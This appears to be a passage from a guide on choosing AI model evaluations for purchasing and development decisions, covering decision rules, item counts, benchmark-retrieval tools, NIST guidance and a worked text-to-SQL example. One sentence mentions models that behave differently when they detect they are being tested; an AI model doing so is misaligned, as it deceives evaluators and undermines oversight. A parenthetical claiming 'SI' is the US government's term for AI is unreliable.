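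5. Fix in advance which result would change the decision.

A decision is a choice between options, such as whether to renew a contract or switch, rather than a general question like "How good is this model?" The decision determines which errors matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out unqualified ones, so they could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

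When writing the claim, it helps to ask whether it is about a criterion or a construct, a distinction from Salaudeen and colleagues. A criterion is something the evaluator can measure directly, such as the share of invoices a model files correctly. A construct, such as reasoning, has to be inferred. Many business decisions need only a criterion. A firm that wants its invoices filed correctly can test the model on a sample of them without a theory of reasoning.

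A good score may come from the capability being tested, but also from memorized items, a shortcut, a lenient grader or luck. A bad score may come from unclear instructions, too small a budget or a faulty answer key. An evaluator can ignore any explanation that would not affect the decision. If a firm's invoices will always have the same layout, it hardly matters whether the model finds the total by understanding the invoice or by reading the bottom right-hand corner.

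A rough calculation can show how much a test is worth. A firm might think there is a 20% chance that its preferred model relies on a shortcut that would lead to $50,000 of errors. If a test would catch the problem 90% of the time, and the firm could then switch to an equally good model at no cost, the test would save an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $9,000. It would be worth buying for $2,000 but not for $20,000. The 20% will usually be a guess, but it can still help rule out tests that cost far too much.

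If no possible result would change the decision, the firm can skip the test. Setting a rule beforehand for which results lead to which choice also stops people from trying several benchmarks and reporting the one their favourite wins. The rule should cover unclear results too. For example, the firm might take the cheaper model if neither is clearly ahead.

Freiesleben and Zezulka add that people should demand more evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. If someone picks the wrong model for drafting birthday greetings, they can easily switch, so a quick look at a leaderboard may be enough.

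### When to prefer a broad suite or a mechanism-based test

A broad suite is the better starting point when the evaluator doesn't know what people will use the model for, doesn't know where it is weak, or has many models to rank. A university that wants one assistant for 20,000 students and staff is in all three situations.

Mechanism-based tests suit a different kind of problem, which a payroll department's tax calculations illustrate well:

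- **The right procedure is well defined.** Tax law says how to get from a salary to the tax due.
- **There is a plausible shortcut.** The model may recall last year's rates from its training text and ignore the new ones in the prompt.
- **The inputs will change.** Governments revise the rates regularly.
- **A hidden failure would be expensive.** Payslips that are wrong by a few dollars may go unnoticed for months.

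The evaluator needs a well-defined procedure to say what the model should do differently from a shortcut, and there is nothing to test for unless a shortcut is plausible. The other two conditions mainly affect whether the test is worth running. In the payroll case, the evaluator can put invented tax rates in the prompt and see whether the model applies them.

Looking inside the model also requires access to its weights, and is justified only when controlled inputs are not enough. For example, an engineer may need to find the faulty part to repair it, or evaluators may suspect that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Curiosity about the mechanism is a good reason for research but seldom a good reason for a buyer to pay for an internal analysis.

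### Tests for six common decisions

The table applies the procedure to six decisions. The first test is usually cheaper or quicker, and the second addresses the most important doubt the first leaves.

| Decision | First test | Second test | What neither shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting models | Broad suite, with scores for each area | Small sample of the expected work | Why a model fails, or how it will handle uses nobody foresaw |
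| Buying a model for one job | Typical inputs with controlled changes | Trial on the organization's own work | Performance after the job or the model changes in untested ways |
| Comparing architectures before a large training run | Small artificial tasks, with settings tuned for each design | Medium-sized training runs on ordinary text | The exact gap at full size |
| Finding the cause of a known failure | Pairs of inputs that differ in one suspected cause | Patching or ablation, with controls | How often the failure occurs in real use |
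| Checking a claim that a model reasons | Pairs on which reasoning and a likely shortcut give different answers | New problems with a different structure | That no other shortcut exists |
| Judging a dangerous-capability threshold | Hard tasks, with strong elicitation | Study of how much the model helps people | That the capability is absent |

When a developer compares architectures, the medium-sized runs are a check on designs that do well on artificial tasks but badly on text.

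An evaluator looking for the cause of a failure already knows it occurs, so another average score adds little. If a chatbot gives wrong delivery dates, the evaluator might change only the date format, then only the time zone, and see which change corrects the answer. If the developer can fix the problem by changing the prompt, they don't need to patch anything.

For a dangerous capability, success on the first test can be enough to trigger precautions, while failure supports only a limited inability argument. A study with people, called an uplift study, measures whether the model improves someone's ability to do a task compared with what they already have, such as an internet search. It can reveal help that falls short of a complete solution, like explaining a step on which a novice would otherwise get stuck. Official guidance on such studies is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best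 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

### How many items a comparison needs

A comparison can have well-chosen items and still have too few of them. If two models each score near a share s on separate sets of n items, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2s(1 − s) / n). Setting the gap equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives

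n = 8s(1 − s) / gap²

For two models that score near 80% and differ by 5 percentage points, n is 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 512 items for each model.

If the real gap is exactly 5 points, chance will shrink the observed gap about as often as it widens it, so the lead on a 512-item test will reach two standard errors only about half the time. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the evaluator needs nearly twice as many items.

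| Real gap near 80% | Items for the gap to equal two standard errors | Items for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 128 | about 250 |
| 5 points | 512 | about 1,000 |
| 2 points | 3,200 | about 6,300 |
| 1 point | 12,800 | about 25,000 |

Giving both models the same items reduces these numbers. If the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the numbers halve, so 256 shared items give the same precision as 512 separate ones. The numbers rise again if the items come in related groups, as MGSM's translations do.

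NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how hard each item is along with how well each model does. It tried them on results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. They help an evaluator learn more from the available items, but they can't make a 50-item test as informative as a 500-item one.

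When several models take the same test, the highest score tends to overstate the winner's true accuracy. If eight models with a true accuracy of 80% each answered 512 items, and their errors were unrelated, the top score would average about 82.5%. Testing the two or three finalists again on fresh items gives a fairer estimate.

### Building a targeted test from existing items

Writing 500 good items takes a lot of work, and published benchmarks may already contain many of the items needed. Two recent tools search for them.

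Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, pooled items from several suites and leaderboards, including HELM. A biochemist who wants help with experiments can type "antibodies", and ONEBench finds the items closest in meaning and ranks the models on those items alone. Since benchmarks use different kinds of score, it converts each item's results to a ranking of the models that took it, then gives each model a strength. In the simplest case,

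P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Under this formula, a model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 on 75% of items. Adding a third model doesn't change the odds between the first two, which avoids the main problem with HELM's win rates. The rankings also stayed close to the original leaderboards when the researchers deleted 95% of the data. Like win rates, though, the rankings ignore the size of each win.

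Ghosh and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the model rankings for 40 concepts with the ranking on the whole pool. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order.

| Items retrieved | Agreement with the overall ranking, random items | Agreement, items on one concept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
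| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The researchers conclude that models specialize, so people should test them on the area they care about. The table supports this to some extent, because rankings on a single concept differ from the overall ranking more than rankings on random items do. But with 100 items, random selection produces about two-thirds as much disagreement with the overall ranking, so most of the difference is probably noise. A buyer who got a surprising ranking from 100 items on antibodies would have little reason to trust it.

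The items may also share a topic with the query without requiring the relevant skill. For example, ONEBench's results for "perfume" include questions about how to store it and about free samples in magazines, which would be of little use to a perfume maker.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for discovering such problems because its main purpose is to show people the items. A user describes a use case in ordinary words, and a language model writes a few sample questions for it. The tool then searches about 70,000 benchmark items for similar ones, and a language model removes those that are clearly off topic. The whole process takes about five seconds.

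Diddee and colleagues found that coverage of programming languages was very uneven. When they searched for test items on writing a function, a language model judged 87% of the results relevant for Python, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A team that programs in Go should therefore be wary of choosing a model by its "coding" score, which may come mostly from Python items.

Diddee and colleagues also found that items on the same subject often ranked models in different orders. Of the eight models they compared, some that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came close to last on HellaSwag items about it. They attribute this to differences in format, scoring and the skill that each item requires. One item retrieved for "solving puzzles" was just a message from someone asking for help with a crossword. With only eight models, a few close scores can also change the order noticeably.

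People should read the retrieved items before using them, because the automatic judge can be too lenient. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, it rated the results' relevance at 0.88 out of 1 on average, while human judges rated it at 0.58. Even a carefully checked set consists of published items, which a model may have seen in training. These tools are good for finding gaps and drafting a test, but an important decision still needs some new items.

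### What official guidance recommends

NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but it also mentions procurement specialists. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organizations that are short of time, expertise or money, as many buyers are.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, built its July 2026 guidance on NIST's draft. The network tells evaluators to state their purpose, define what they want to measure and then survey the available benchmarks. For each benchmark, they should record whether it measures the ability directly, measures something related or predicts a later outcome. They should also read some items, check that the test is neither too easy nor too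 hard for the models, and consider the number and variety of items, the risk that the models were trained on them, and the cost.

It also advises evaluators to have a reason for grading automatically, because the wish to automate pushes them towards measuring whatever a machine can mark. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model writes persuasive reports may end up counting spelling mistakes. The advice on grading and prompts is to grade every model the same way, but to use the same prompts only if that suits the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what each model can do at its best may need a different prompt for each. This seems right, so HELM's fixed prompts and Epoch AI's use of each model's highest score can both be reasonable, for different decisions.

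The network's guidance does not cover how to build a new test, how to interpret results, or most tests of agents, so it is most useful to someone who has already decided to use an existing automated benchmark. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, begins earlier, with a four-stage method in which an organization starts from its own objectives and then assembles tests to fit them. A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes this order, having seen organizations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk.

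NIST also runs tests on data that models can't have seen in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will initially cover models that handle both images and text, so for now it is of limited help to someone buying a model for text alone.

### A worked example: buying a text-to-SQL model

The staff of a hypothetical mail-order firm want to ask questions of its database in plain English. The firm renames and adds columns every few months. It has to choose one of eight models or keep paying analysts to write the queries. The numbers that follow are invented.

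The firm needs to know whether a model will write correct queries for its staff, including after the database changes. A model might score well because the column names are familiar, since many databases have a column called "price" or "ship_date", or score badly because the prompt lays out the schema in a confusing way.

For the broad screen, which costs almost nothing, the firm looks up the eight models' scores on coding benchmarks, drops the models that are clearly weaker or too expensive, and keeps three. It doesn't try to rank models whose scores differ by a point or two.

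**Renamed columns.** The firm then takes 400 varied requests for which its analysts have already written correct queries. It runs each request against three versions of the schema: the original, one in which it has renamed a column the request doesn't need, and one in which it has renamed a column the request does need. The new names are as clear as the old ones, such as "dispatch_date" for "ship_date", because a name like "col_17" would make the task harder even for a person.

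To grade a model's query, the firm runs it on two copies of the database with different contents and compares the results with those of the analysts' query. It compares results because two correct queries can look quite different, and it uses two copies because a wrong query can give the right answer on one by luck. The firm decides beforehand to drop any model whose score falls by more than 5 points when a column the query needs is renamed.

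| Model | Original names | Unneeded column renamed | Needed column renamed | Right with both original and renamed needed column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 90% | 74% | 71% |
| B | 86% | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| C | 82% | 73% | 72% | 67% |

Model A would have scored highest on an ordinary test, but it loses 17 points when a schema name it needs is changed and almost nothing when an unneeded one is, so it seems to depend on familiar names. Model C loses about as much either way, so any change to the schema probably hurts it. The firm keeps Model B, whose loss is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about a 1-point gain to a 5-point loss.

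A harder version would reuse an old name. If "ship_date" now holds the date the customer wants delivery, a model that relies on the name's familiar meaning will write a query that runs but gives a wrong answer. That mistake is harder to notice than using a name that no longer exists, which produces an error message. The firm could add 50 such requests if it ever reuses names.

The firm does not need to inspect the models' internals. The renamed columns have already distinguished the models, and in Habibi and colleagues' text-to-SQL experiment, exact-match scores distinguished the two models tested at least as well as patching did. Internal inspection would make more sense if the firm had A's weights, wanted to repair it, and found that further training on varied names did not help.

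**Trial on its own queries.** Finally, the firm collects 300 new requests from staff in all departments and has B answer them on a read-only copy of the database. Shibaev and colleagues likewise recommend trials with the intended users when the use is narrow. The firm sorts the answers into right, wrong with a warning (such as a crash), and wrong without one, because a query that crashes wastes a minute, while a plausible wrong total can end up in a report. It will adopt B if at least 85% of the answers are right and no more than 2% are wrong without warning.

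B gets 258 right (86%), 36 queries fail visibly, and 6 (2%) return wrong answers that look fine. B only just passes, and with 300 requests, the true rate of unnoticed errors could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Kane's last step is useful here because the firm can narrow the claim instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. The results support using B for everyday questions, such as how many parcels left the warehouse yesterday, but not putting its totals into the annual accounts unless an analyst has checked the query.

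The firm should also score each department separately, because an overall score of 86% could hide a much lower one for warehouse staff who use their own jargon. It should keep the 400 requests and rerun them whenever the supplier updates the model or someone changes the schema.
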